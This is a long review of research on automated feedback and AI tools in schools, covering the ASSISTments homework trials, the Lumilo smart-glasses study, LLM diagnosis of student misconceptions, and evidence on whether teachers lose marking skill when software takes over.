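The interviews record what teachers and students expected of automated feedback. Most of the teachers had little experience with AI, four hadn't opened the demonstration tool before their interview, and the students only heard it described. The tool commented on spelling, punctuation, grammar and vocabulary in the writing of eight- and nine-year-olds. The study shows what teachers value in marking, but it can't show whether teachers who stop marking know their students less well.

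A secondary English teacher makes the critics' case from experience in Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026). The teacher writes that reading thousands of essays and stories over 20 years has sharpened an instinct for what students are thinking. The teacher starts reading the first class's work while later classes are still writing, and so finds out early whether the instructions need changing. When a problem comes up in many essays, the teacher covers it in a later lesson.

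The same teacher has almost 200 students, and commenting on a set of essays can take weeks. When the work has to go back sooner, some students get only a score. The teacher also pastes in stock comments, and suggests that listing the most frequent ones can show where groups of students are struggling. Software could count those comments just as well, but reading students' ideas with the next lesson in mind would be hard to replace.

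Marking drill work by hand can also completely fail to reveal a student's difficulty. Brown and colleagues describe a boy who followed a consistent but wrong method in arithmetic, while his teacher believed for much of a school year that his errors were random. In longer sums, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one, so 5 + 8 in the units column came to 1. He got simple sums such as 17 + 8 right, possibly by counting on his fingers. When a word problem required adding 2,975 and 1,828, he correctly chose to add but got 3,191. He had done the sum on scrap paper, so the teacher saw only a wrong answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

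A program can compare answers with known bugs consistently from one exercise to the next. Even in 1977, the software needed only about two seconds of computing time to try all the addition and subtraction bugs in its list, including combinations. *MalruleLib* (2026) extends the approach to other areas of mathematics, where students may believe, for example, that 0.29 is larger than 0.3 because 29 is larger than 3.

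But many children's errors don't match a known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that the early subtraction programs could not diagnose about half of the children whose work they analysed. Some of those children were presumably guessing, making slips or switching between methods. Students might switch because, in Brown and VanLehn's theory, they improvise when they get stuck, for instance on taking 8 from 2, and could improvise differently the next day. A teacher would have to talk to such a student to find out what the difficulty is.

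Teachers need to see students' work, as the critics say, but they don't need to correct all of it. A teacher could let software mark 120 tests and then read ten of them closely, which might reveal more than hurrying through all 120. The risk is that the teacher won't read the ten, since nothing forces them to. A teacher who marks by hand at least sees every page and might notice a pattern.

What students are asked to do also matters. In *What Students Gain When Teachers — Not AI — Grade Students' Work* (Allgood and Aniefuna, 2026), Masheika Allgood recalls a year of teaching English to seventh-graders in Florida. Allgood began with tests of the skills the year's work would require, such as comparing and contrasting, and mapped the results for every class to decide where to spend more time. Four or five weeks later, students used songs, crosswords and quizzes to show what they had learned.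 Allgood reports that every student passed the state exam. This is one teacher's recollection, and the article uses it to argue for grading by hand. But much of the value seems to have come from choosing the right questions and acting on the answers, and software could have marked at least some of the tests.

### How well LLMs identify misconceptions

An LLM could in principle supply both evidence and knowledge of misconceptions by reading a student's work and suggesting what caused the errors. *What Don't You Understand?* (2026) explores this for whole courses, using models to look for shared misconceptions in quiz answers and lecture transcripts. Tests on individual students show that naming a misconception is harder than noticing a mistake.

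*MisconceptDialogue* (2026) gave small, downloadable models 220 mathematics problems and asked them to choose the misconception behind each error from a list of 55. The best model was right 54.5% of the time, compared with less than 2% for random guessing. The model that was best at detecting mistakes was the worst at explaining them, and never got more than 25.5% right. All the models identified faulty procedures more easily than faulty concepts. This makes them less useful to teachers, because a simple program can already find faulty procedures like the reversed column. Larger models would probably do better, but the gap between detecting and explaining mistakes fits the earlier finding that LLMs struggle to describe incorrect work.

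Diagnosing misconceptions from real conversations with students is harder still. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, used 922 online tutoring conversations in which the tutor was fairly or completely sure what the student had misunderstood. When Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from 2025, chose directly from all 546 misconceptions in the collection, its first choices were worse than those of a program that matched keywords.

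Results improved when the researchers split the task into stages. The model first described the misconception in its own words, another program found the closest descriptions on the list, and the model then ranked them. A small downloadable model that the researchers had trained on some of the conversations did best overall. The stages may have helped so much because the list was long. In *MisconceptDialogue*, which had only 55 options, a similar method helped the weakest model but not the strongest.

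One conversation shows why even a good model can be unable to tell which mistake a student made. The student chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor recorded that the student confused squaring with doubling, while the model's first choice was that the student multiplied the base by the exponent. Both explanations give 14 because the exponent is 2. Asking for 7³ could have helped distinguish them, since a student who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21. But the tutor explained that 7² means 7 × 7, accepted the answer 49 and ended the conversation without asking how the student got 14.

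## How tutoring software and dashboards direct the teacher's attention

When software marks practice work, the teacher no longer sees every answer. Many products therefore include a dashboard, a screen that summarises students' answers, errors and progress. Suppose a class is solving 3(x + 4) = 21 for homework. A student who multiplies only the first term in the bracket types 17/3, and the software immediately marks it wrong and offers a hint. The next morning the teacher sees on the dashboard that nine of the 25 students typed 17/3. She spends ten minutes on brackets instead of going through every question, then sits down with the two students who were still stuck after the hint. After the class practises again that evening, she can check the next report to see whether her explanation worked.

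Students gain directly from this loop because they find out immediately that an answer is wrong. They may also gain indirectly, if the dashboard leads the teacher to the right error or student. The argument for automated feedback depends on this indirect gain, but an experiment that compares classes with and without the software measures both gains together.

### The homework trial in Maine

ASSISTments is a free online platform for maths homework, developed at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. Teachers assign problems from their usual textbook. Students type in their answers and get immediate corrections and often hints. The teacher's report is a grid with a row for each student and a column for each problem. It also shows what percentage of the class got each problem right and which wrong answers were common.

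In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) tested the ASSISTments platform in Maine, where the state gives every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. They paired most of the schools by earlier test scores and size, then randomly chose one school from each pair to use ASSISTments. The other schools kept their usual homework and got the platform two years later. Teachers with ASSISTments had three days of training in the first summer, two more in the next, and about six hours with a coach who visited their classrooms. The training encouraged them to focus on the problems students got wrong and to discuss common wrong answers to address the misunderstandings behind them.

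The researchers gave the teachers a year to get used to ASSISTments and measured its effect on the next year's students. Among 2,850 students in 43 schools, those with the platform scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardised maths test at the end of seventh grade. The gain was 0.29 SD for students who had started in the lower half and 0.12 SD for the rest. Students spent 14 hours on the platform over the year, less than the 18 to 24 the researchers had expected.

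Blueprints' *ASSISTments*, an entry in a registry of programmes for young people, states that teachers opened 75% of the reports available to them, citing a further analysis of the trial that Murphy and colleagues published in 2020. SRI's *ASSISTments Efficacy & Replication Studies*, a summary by the institute that ran the trial, adds that teachers used the platform to target their teaching to students' needs. Homework review therefore seems to have become more targeted, as the designers intended.

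Murphy and colleagues could not show that scores rose because review became more targeted. They used a mediation test, which estimates how much of a programme's effect passes through an intermediate step. If the software makes review more targeted by an amount *a*, and each unit of targeting raises scores by *b*, then *a* × *b* is the gain that came through review. Their estimate of this gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and SRI calls the role of targeted review "unclear".

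The trial may have missed a real effect, because it had only 87 teachers and targeted review is hard to measure well. A teacher who goes over question 6 because most of the class missed it has targeted the review, whether she finds out what confused the students or just repeats the method.

Still, immediate feedback might explain much of the gain by itself. Roschelle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 63 students all did their homework on computers. One group got feedback from the computer immediately, and the other got it from the teacher the next day. The first group did better on the test afterwards. The experiment covered only two days of lessons, but it suggests that students can benefit from faster correction even if their teacher does nothing differently.

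### The replication in North Carolina

A second trial tested ASSISTments in 63 North Carolina schools, with a more varied group of students and less help from the platform's developers. Local maths coaches supported the teachers this time, according to *Efficacy of ASSISTments Online Homework Support for Middle School Mathematics Learning*, the grant record from the Institute of Education Sciences, the government agency that paid for the trial. This support is closer to what a school could expect if it adopted the platform without a research team.

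The trial could not use its planned main test because schools closed in March 2020 and the state cancelled that spring's exams. The researchers instead used the state maths test that the students took at the end of eighth grade, a year after the programme had ended. *Promising Long Term Effects of ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that students from the ASSISTments schools scored 0.10 SD higher. Their eighth-grade teachers could also use the platform, so some students may have used it for more than a year.

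The result covers 5,991 of the 9,073 students who were eligible at the start. According to Blueprints, many of the missing students were advanced and had moved on to high school courses, so they took a different test. The two groups lost almost the same share of students, so the losses probably didn't favour either group, but the trial provides little evidence about the strongest students.

In North Carolina, too, teachers changed how they reviewed homework, according to *Implementing and Evaluating ASSISTments Online Math Homework Support At large Scale* (2023). Students in the same study who used ASSISTments more had better results. This is weak evidence that ASSISTments helped, because students who reliably do their homework would probably do better anyway.

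The two trials differed in which students benefited most. Weaker students gained the most in Maine, but in North Carolina the effect may have been larger for stronger students, according to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for ASSISTments* (2024). (Arnold Ventures, a foundation, helped pay for the follow-up.) The North Carolina difference fell short of the usual threshold for significance, and the pandemic disrupted these students' schooling. Still, if dashboards reliably led teachers to the students furthest behind, the Maine pattern should have appeared again.

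### Training teachers to use the reports

If teachers need knowledge and methods as well as data, training might make the reports more useful. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments*, evaluated a version of the programme for middle schools, many of them rural. Teachers from different schools met online eight times for 75 minutes, with activities in between, and discussed how to choose problems, read the reports and plan reviews.

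The researchers matched the 2,855 students of 59 teachers with similar students elsewhere, instead of running the randomised trial they had planned. The overall difference in scores was 0.04 SD, which could easily be due to chance, but students who had started below the 50th percentile gained 0.10 SD.

| | Maine | North Carolina | Online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Random assignment of schools | Random assignment of schools | Matched students |
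| Time of test | End of the year of use | One year later | End of the year of use |
| Effect on maths scores | 0.18 SD | 0.10 SD | 0.04 SD, not significant |
| Larger gains for | Weaker students | Possibly stronger students | Weaker students |

According to the evaluation, the programme's impact came partly from the online meetings, but its design can't show this because no group of teachers used ASSISTments without the meetings. Students whose teachers took full part in the training did slightly better than their matches, by 0.06 SD. This difference could also be due to chance, and keen teachers may get better results with or without meetings.

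Teachers who participated more in the training, or used the platform more, did not report using data more in their teaching (all correlations were below 0.1). Participation was high, which left little variation to analyse, but the result is still discouraging for the idea that a few meetings will help teachers use reports to improve their lessons.

Teachers who more often used results to guide a class review of homework, especially by projecting the report for everyone to see, had students who scored higher. Each step up the 0-to-2 scale for this practice was associated with scores about 0.09 SD higher. Adjusting lessons in response to the data, which is closer to what Black and Wiliam meant by formative assessment, had no detectable link with scores. Both measures rely on self-reports from 59 teachers, so neither result is conclusive about what works.

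The same evaluation contains an awkward finding for advocates of automated feedback. Teachers estimated how long they spent on various tasks each week, once before they started with ASSISTments and once after:

| Minutes per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | 70 | 39 |
| Reviewing or grading student work | 109 | 73 |
| Planning lessons | 100 | 81 |
| Revising plans in response to student work | 58 | 38 |
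| Giving individual students feedback | 68 | 40 |

Together these tasks took about two and a quarter hours less. But teachers also spent more than 40% less time on individual feedback, a larger cut than in grading, and less time revising their plans in response to students' work. The saved time was supposed to support these activities. Feng and colleagues count the reduction in individual feedback as a saving, worth about $25,000 across the 59 teachers.

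The figures come from memory, and there was no comparison group, so the drop may partly reflect the time of year or a wish to please the researchers. Teachers may also have cut only the feedback that the software now gave, such as telling a student which answers were wrong, in which case students lost little. But the table shows no sign that teachers spent the hours they saved working with individual students.

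WestEd's *Scaling Teachers' Professional Development for ASSISTments Companion Report* (2025) presents two teachers as success cases. One used the data to form small groups, and the other gave students tailored help while they worked. These cases show what teachers can do with such reports, but they don't indicate how many teachers will do it. SRI is evaluating a separate programme, iCoachTEAM, that coaches middle-school maths teachers in using technology.

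### Glasses that show who is stuck

All three studies of ASSISTments tested the corrections for students and the reports for teachers together. An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University separated the two by having every student practise with the same intelligent tutoring system and varying only the information the teacher received.

*Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, a program for smart glasses. The designers began by asking teachers which "superpowers" they would like to have in class. They learned that teachers rely heavily on students' faces and body language, so a screen that made them look down would take away information as well as add it. With the glasses on, a teacher sees symbols floating above students' heads. A red question mark, for example, means that a student probably won't master a skill without more help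 than the software can give. The teacher can also call up a list of the skills a student is struggling with and examples of the student's recent errors.

Before the experiment, the designers tried Lumilo with 14 teachers and 304 students and tracked how the teachers divided their time. They kept changing the design until classroom observation and a statistical model of how students learn suggested that it directed teachers' attention where students needed it most.

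The experiment itself, which Holstein, McLaren and Aleven published in 2018, involved 18 middle-school classes and eight experienced maths teachers. The researchers assigned the classes at random to one of three conditions:

- The teacher walked around the room as usual, without glasses.
- The teacher wore glasses that could show any student's screen from a distance, but gave no alerts or analysis.
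- The teacher wore the full version of Lumilo.

The researchers assigned classes separately for each teacher, so differences in teaching ability should not explain the results. Students took a 15-minute test on linear equations, practised for two lessons and took another test. The analysis covered 286 of the 343 students who took part.

Students learned more when their teacher had the full version of the glasses than when the teacher had the basic version or none. The gap between students who started with more knowledge and those who started with less also seemed to narrow, as one would expect if the alerts drew teachers towards struggling students.

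Students avoided work less when they saw their teacher wearing the glasses, whether or not the teacher was using them, according to The Hechinger Report's *The psychological impact of student surveillance on learning*. The researchers, quoted in the British education magazine Tes (2018), suggested that students may have been more motivated because they knew someone was monitoring them. If the trial had compared the full version only with ordinary teaching, and not with the basic glasses, part of this effect would have looked like a result of the alerts.

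This is the best evidence that information can make a teacher's help more valuable, since the software gave the same corrections in every class. But the experiment covered only two lessons on one topic in a small number of classes, and the people who designed the glasses also ran it. Both the glasses and the extra attention were new to the students. The experiment also doesn't show whether teachers would still respond to the symbols months into a normal school year.

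### From an alert to useful help

Teachers wearing the glasses spent an average of only 24 seconds per visit with a student, though they often came back several times in a lesson. Holstein and Aleven observed that in many of these visits, the teacher encouraged the student or asked a question, such as why they had subtracted *x* from one side, without explaining the mathematics. This was often all the student needed to get unstuck.

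A student who has read three of the tutoring system's hints about brackets may not need a fourth explanation, but a question from the teacher can make the student stop and think about the step. Sometimes the teacher gave a correction from across the room. One teacher told Carnegie Mellon University about reminding a student to use the negative and apply it to both sides. This is the same kind of feedback that drill software gives, and it doesn't establish why the student left the sign out.

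Teachers also questioned Lumilo's assessments, using the examples of recent errors to check them and look for a deeper cause. In one class, the glasses indicated that a seventh-grader might be off task. The teacher knew this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student had just gone through a break-up, so the teacher offered a day off from maths. The alert was accurate about the behaviour, but a teacher who didn't know the student might have told them off.

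Looking closely at a student's work may matter more than walking over. Karumbaiah, Borchers and colleagues (2023), in *Teacher Noticing and Student Learning in Human-AI Partnered Classrooms*, analysed data the glasses had recorded for 173 students in ten of the classes. For each student, they counted how often the teacher looked in the student's direction, came within four feet, and opened the screen with details of the student's errors. Only opening the details predicted how much a student improved, after controlling for what the student already knew and how they worked with the software. The researchers had expected visits to have the strongest link with learning.

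The link was modest and explained about 3% of the differences in improvement. The teachers chose whose details to open, so the data can't show that opening them helped. The model also didn't account for which teacher a student had, and a teacher who often consulted the details may have been better in other ways. The researchers had a program drop the less useful variables, which tends to make the remaining links look more certain than they are. Visits may have mattered too, but the sensors counted a teacher who was only passing a desk, which could have hidden the effect.

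The teachers opened the details more often for students who took longer over each step, but there was no clear relation to how much students had known at the start. In interviews, teachers said that they sometimes looked up several high achievers in a row to judge how far the whole class had got. That is a sensible use of the information, but it shows that a tool for finding struggling students doesn't determine whom teachers look at.

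### How the loop fails

The simplest failure is that the teacher doesn't look at the dashboard, or looks and then teaches the lesson already planned. In the study of online training, teachers viewed about two-thirds of the ASSISTments reports, and the share they viewed had no detectable relation to their students' scores. This is unsurprising, because opening a report changes nothing by itself. Developers can easily count opened reports, so they may be tempted to treat the count as evidence that teachers use the data.

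Wrong alerts are harder to avoid because most students are not stuck at any given moment. Suppose three students in a class of 30 need help. A system that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the others will raise an average of 2.4 correct alerts and about four false ones. More than 60% of its alerts are wrong, even though it classifies most students correctly.

False alerts waste more time the longer the teacher stays with each student. If each visit is a quick nudge of 24 seconds, responding to all the alerts takes about two and a half minutes, and the false ones do little harm. If the teacher spends five minutes with each student to work out the cause of an error, the same alerts take 32 minutes, most of a lesson. After several long conversations prompted by false alerts, a teacher may start to ignore the alerts altogether.

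A dashboard draws attention to what the software can record. Some students in the ASSISTments study had trouble typing answers in the required format, so a report could mark correct mathematics as wrong. Some teachers preferred paper for tasks that involved drawings or detailed working. If teachers set fewer of these tasks because the platform handles them badly, or don't review them in class because they are missing from the report, the software changes what they teach as well as how they check students' work.

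An accurate report can still hide an important difference between errors. Two subtraction bugs both give 35 for 71 − 46, but a dashboard would list them as one common wrong answer, and the teacher might mistake this grouping for a diagnosis.

Teachers can overlook quiet students in several ways. A teacher who focuses on the problems most of the class missed will skip the one that only two students got wrong. Students who copy answers or rely on hints may appear to be doing well. A student who works steadily, gets seven out of ten and never asks for help may not trigger any alert, even if the three errors have the same cause every week.

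Even without software, teachers overlook quiet students. Karumbaiah and colleagues cite research in which teachers looked mostly at students who were misbehaving. Lumilo could alert teachers to some silent signs of difficulty, such as sitting idle or avoiding hints, that a teacher across the room would probably miss. Software can therefore make the problem better or worse, depending on what its designers choose to flag. A teacher can check for students the alerts miss by reading the work of a few students who have had none, a different few each week.

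### Dashboards that answer questions

The software in these experiments used answer keys, written rules and statistical models made for mathematics. LLMs could let a teacher ask a dashboard questions in ordinary words instead of searching through a grid. For example, she might ask which students got the brackets right on Monday and wrong on Thursday, and what their errors had in common.

*AIED's Unfinished Mission* (2026) proposes a successor to Lumilo that would have access to every student's work with the software and to estimates of their skills, engagement and mood. It would also prompt the teacher for information, such as whether a particular student had been distracted in class, and use the reply to correct its own estimate. An American research institute, INVITE, is developing a prototype called Project Keating, but the paper reports no classroom results.

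Letting the teacher correct the system would address a weakness of existing dashboards, which have no information about a break-up or a missed breakfast. But it would take time, because a teacher with 120 students could get many questions from the system. An LLM's written summary is also harder to check than a grid of student answers. A teacher can see in a column of wrong answers that nine students typed 17/3, but if she reads in a summary that nine students "struggle with the distributive property", she has to open their work to check. She would have good reason to do so, because the models that Lucy and colleagues tested were worst at describing work that contained mistakes.

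## Whether teachers lose skill when software gives the feedback

To check a summary like "nine students struggle with the distributive property", a teacher has to read the students' work and recognise what went wrong. She needs the same skill to review draft comments or overrule a score. Critics of automated feedback worry that teachers who rely on software will lose this skill, which they call deskilling. The word covers three different claims:

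- Experienced teachers who stop marking get worse at it, much as people forget a language they no longer speak.
- New teachers who have marked very little by hand never become good at it.
- Teachers remain as skilled as before but lose control, because whoever sets up the software now determines what counts as good work.

Feedback software could erode experienced teachers' skill, keep new teachers from developing it, or reduce teachers' control over marks, and each possibility needs different evidence. To find out whether skill fades, researchers could take the tool away from experienced teachers and compare their diagnoses of student errors with those of colleagues who had never used it. To find out whether new teachers fail to learn, they could follow trainees who mark by hand and trainees who don't. Neither study would detect a loss of control, because a teacher could diagnose errors perfectly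 and still have no say in her students' marks.

Teachers could lose a lot of practice if software takes over marking. Doyle and colleagues cite an estimate that teachers in England spend over six hours a week on it, which comes to more than 230 hours in a 39-week school year. Much of this marking, though, is poor practice at diagnosing why students make mistakes. A teacher learns nothing from correcting "goed" to "went" for the hundredth time, but may learn something from wondering why a student who got it right last week has gone back to "goed".

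### People who supervise machines

The best-known argument that automation erodes skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants. It considers operators who watch a computer run the plant and take over only when it fails. These operators get no practice at running the plant, so they are badly prepared to take over. Failures also tend to call for unusual actions, so operators ought to be more skilled than they were before automation.

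Industrial plant operators need general knowledge of how the plant behaves, and they recall it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge adds that this knowledge develops only through use and feedback on whether it worked. Operators also need a sense of what the plant is doing at the moment. In manually controlled plants, they sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense.

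A teacher keeps up both kinds of knowledge by marking. She remembers that answering 26 to 52 − 38 suggests a misunderstanding, and which of her students gave that answer last week. If software has marked everything since September and an alert in March sends her to one student's work, she, like an operator who has just walked in, doesn't know what led up to it.

Requiring teachers to approve every comment may not help much. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Industrial plants tried to keep operators alert by making them write a log, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A teacher can presumably approve 120 comments without noticing what they say.

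Better software makes this problem worse. Plant operators stay in practice when alarms are frequent, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training. The teaching assistants who used FeedbackWriter reversed about one in nine of the AI's judgements, which gave them a reason to keep reading. If a later model were wrong once in 200 judgements, they would have far less reason to read closely and far less practice at correcting it.

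Bainbridge warns that automating the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, which also challenges the economic case for automated feedback. Autor, Levy and Murnane treat routine and nonroutine work as separate inputs, so in their model handing over the routine part leaves the rest intact. But if a teacher stays good at diagnosis by reading routine work, her nonroutine work will suffer when she stops reading it.

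Teachers will probably lose skill more slowly than plant operators. A teacher can reread an essay the next day, whereas an operator may have only seconds to respond. Teachers also practise diagnosis whenever they question a student in class, but operators have nowhere else to practise manual control. One of Bainbridge's remedies is to have operators control the plant manually for a short period in each shift. A teacher could similarly mark one set of work in every five or six without software.

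The argument has held up in other fields. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* examined three areas where technology plays a critical role and concluded that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### Colonoscopies after AI

In medicine, researchers have measured how well experienced professionals work without a tool they have got used to. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible growths on the live video. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

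The researchers compared examinations that the doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

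Deskilling is only one possible cause of the decline, because the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups. The centres did many more colonoscopies in the second period, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. Since such tools usually raise the detection rate, the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too.

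The study makes it more plausible that teachers would lose skill, though it doesn't indicate how much. It suggests that very experienced people can come to depend on a tool within months. But finding a growth in a moving video is a fast visual search, and the closest task in marking is spotting errors on a page. Working out why a student wrote 26 is slower and relies on comparing explanations, so that skill may fade less.

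The doctors also kept performing complete examinations, so they may have become less watchful rather than less skilled. A teacher who hands all drill feedback to software stops giving it, and might lose more than the doctors did.

Trials in education have mostly measured students' results while their teachers still had the tool. The FeedbackWriter trial did take the AI away from half of the assistants for the second essay, but it gave the AI to the other half at the same time. No group worked without AI throughout, so the trial can't separate a loss of skill from ordinary differences between the two assignments.

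### Anchoring on the software's score

A teacher who has lost no skill at all may still mark differently after seeing the software's score. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. A simple way to describe it is

final mark = (1 − *w*) × teacher's own mark + *w* × software's mark,

where *w* is 0 for a teacher who ignores the software and 1 for a teacher who copies it.

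Anchoring would do the most harm where software bunches marks in the middle. Suppose a teacher with *w* = 0.5 would give two essays a 6 and a 1 on her own. After seeing typical scores from the downloadable models that Rangel and Davalos tested, she would give them about 5.0 and 1.6. The gap between them would shrink from 5 points to 3.4, although each mark would seem to her a reasonable compromise.

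Exam boards faced the same problem long before AI. In 1979, Roger Murphy reported that British examiners who re-marked scripts stayed closer to the first examiner's marks when they could see those marks. Teachers might resist a program's score more than a colleague's, or they might trust it more because it looks objective.

Teachers and software may agree often because both are right, so high agreement doesn't prove anchoring. The FeedbackWriter assistants kept a slightly larger share of the AI's judgements than an expert agreed with in a sample of essays. The assistants may have accepted some judgements they would not have made themselves, or the expert may have been stricter.

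An experiment could separate these explanations by showing teachers the same essays with scores that researchers had randomly raised or lowered. If raising the displayed score by two points raised the teachers' marks by one, *w* would be 0.5. It should also include some teachers who see no score, since comparing their own marks with a score might make teachers more careful.

Software can also reduce anchoring by showing its output later. In the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the assistants graded the answer before seeing the AI's draft, so the draft could not influence their first judgement, though it sometimes made them reconsider. Grading first also keeps the assistants in practice, but it saves them no grading time.

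### A trial with 193 teachers in Turkey

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth tested how giving teachers an AI assistant affects their students. The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools in Turkey. Teachers were randomly assigned either to carry on as usual or to receive a GPT-4o-based tool that the researchers had adapted to the national curriculum. Some of the teachers with the tool also got weekly reminders showing how much they had used it.

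The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools. Because each student took several courses, it included more than 14,000 student-course combinations, according to *Efficient ≠ Good*, a commentary on the trial by education researcher Kirschner.

Students' intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in the subject for its own sake, was 0.11 standard deviations lower when their teachers had the tool, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The students rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Motivation fell further among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial.

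Average exam results did not change significantly. But among students of lower-performing teachers, achievement fell by 0.129 standard deviations and confidence by 0.183. Kirschner reports no reliable sign of harm among students of stronger teachers, and possibly a small benefit. Outside examiners set the exams, so the teachers' own grading standards can't explain the difference.

How the teachers used the tool may explain some of this. In about two-thirds of their conversations with it, they asked for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Far fewer conversations were about misconceptions or adapting work to different students. The median conversation contained two messages from the teacher. Sungu told Barshay that teachers "might be using AI as a crutch" (*Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, 2026). He suspects that stronger teachers treated the output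 as a first draft, while weaker ones used it unchanged.

Sungu suggests that lessons became duller because teachers lost their personal voice. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Students may have disliked generic worksheets even from teachers who revised them carefully.

The finding about weaker teachers also depends on how the study identified them. Barshay explains that it classed teachers as lower-performing if their students had lower marks before the trial. A good teacher with a struggling class could end up in this group, so the tool may have harmed struggling students as much as weak teachers.

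Kirschner notes that the exams had a ceiling effect, with many students scoring close to the maximum. A strong student could learn somewhat less and still get full marks, so the exams may have hidden some of the harm in stronger classes.

Teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, so the trial measured the effect of offering one particular tool. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* gives this as a reason the trial might understate the risks. If many teachers in the comparison group also used chatbots to write worksheets, the two groups would differ less than a group with AI and a group without it.

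The reported results cover students' motivation, confidence and achievement, and teachers' beliefs about AI. Their most important limit as evidence on deskilling is that they do not measure whether teachers diagnosed errors less well once they lost the tool. Students could have learned less simply because the materials were worse, and their teachers might have taught as well as ever after going back to their own materials.

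The tool also mainly replaced preparation rather than feedback. The two are related, because a teacher who writes her own questions can choose ones that reveal a misunderstanding, as 83 − 27 does for the two subtraction bugs. A teacher who accepts the first worksheet a chatbot produces gets no practice at this. Software that only marks should do less harm here, because the teacher still chooses the questions.

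On average, the teachers' views on whether AI helps students learn did not change, but those who had used it more before the trial became more pessimistic and those who had used it less became more optimistic. Sungu uses AI to make games and polls for his university classes. He told Barshay that the output "just looks great" at first, but that improving it takes as much time as the tool saves him.

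### How teachers learn the skill in the first place

University teachers have begun to worry about losing their skill at giving feedback. Winstone, Gravett and colleagues (2026), in *The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI*, describe feedback as a professional craft that involves trust and a relationship with the student as well as written comments. Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* (2026) reports their warning that outsourcing feedback to AI could bring "stagnation in educators' skill".

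Stagnation means that teachers stop getting better, which is a more modest claim than saying their skills fade. It would matter most for teachers who still have a lot to learn. The paper is a conceptual argument with no experiment, so it can't show how likely stagnation is.

Winstone also told Times Higher Education that teachers who outsource too much marking lose feedback on their own teaching. This differs from losing skill, because a teacher could still be able to use that feedback if they had it. Winstone does see a place for AI, such as in drawing together the comments a student has received from different lecturers over several years.

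In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on skills their supervisors had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation of operators could not be expected to have those skills. Schools may be in a similar position. The English teacher who wrote in Edutopia about 20 years of reading essays could probably hand much of the marking to software and still spot a weak comment. A teacher who starts work with marking software would have to learn to do that some other way.

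Evidence from students makes the worry more concrete, since they too are learning to do something that AI can do for them. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gave some high school students GPT-4 while they practised mathematics, then tested them without it. Students who had used an ordinary chat version did 17% worse on the test than students who had never had access. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

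AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Students given access to AI did better on tests without it immediately afterward and still had a smaller advantage a week later. The gains lasted for those who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The students seem to have chosen how to use it, so keener students may have been more likely to use it as a tutor.

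A trainee teacher can use a chatbot as a tutor, asking why a student might have written 26 and testing the suggestion on the next problem, or can have it do the writing and forward its comments to the class. If teachers learn as the undergraduates did, a trainee who uses it as a tutor would keep more skill at diagnosing errors. However, that skill takes years to learn, and the undergraduates had a single timed assignment.

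Software may teach beginners something that marking without it wouldn't. Some of the teaching assistants in the FeedbackWriter trial said the software had taught them the rubric. Novices also saved the most time with Aila, a lesson-planning tool, though this doesn't show that they became better at planning. A beginner who marks alone gets little feedback on her diagnoses of students' errors, so she may repeat the same mistaken explanation for years.

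Bainbridge's other remedy for lost practice is the simulator. Teachers already had one, the arithmetic game BUGGY, which seemed to make student teachers better at describing pupils' errors. But she also warns that learning to recognise known faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones. This applies to teaching too, because many children's errors match no known bug.

AI can give feedback on a trainee's reasoning as well as on the final answer. In 2023, Michael Sailer and colleagues published an experiment with 178 student teachers, who read about simulated pupils with possible learning difficulties and wrote what they thought the problem was and why. Some then saw an expert's solution, while others got feedback on what was missing from their answers, based on a neural network's analysis of the text.

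The student teachers who got the tailored feedback later justified their diagnoses better, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. The cases involved conditions such as dyslexia, so the result may not carry over to everyday marking, such as finding errors in a subtraction exercise. Still, it shows that AI can train part of the skill critics expect it to erode, if it comments on teachers' reasoning instead of doing the reasoning for them.

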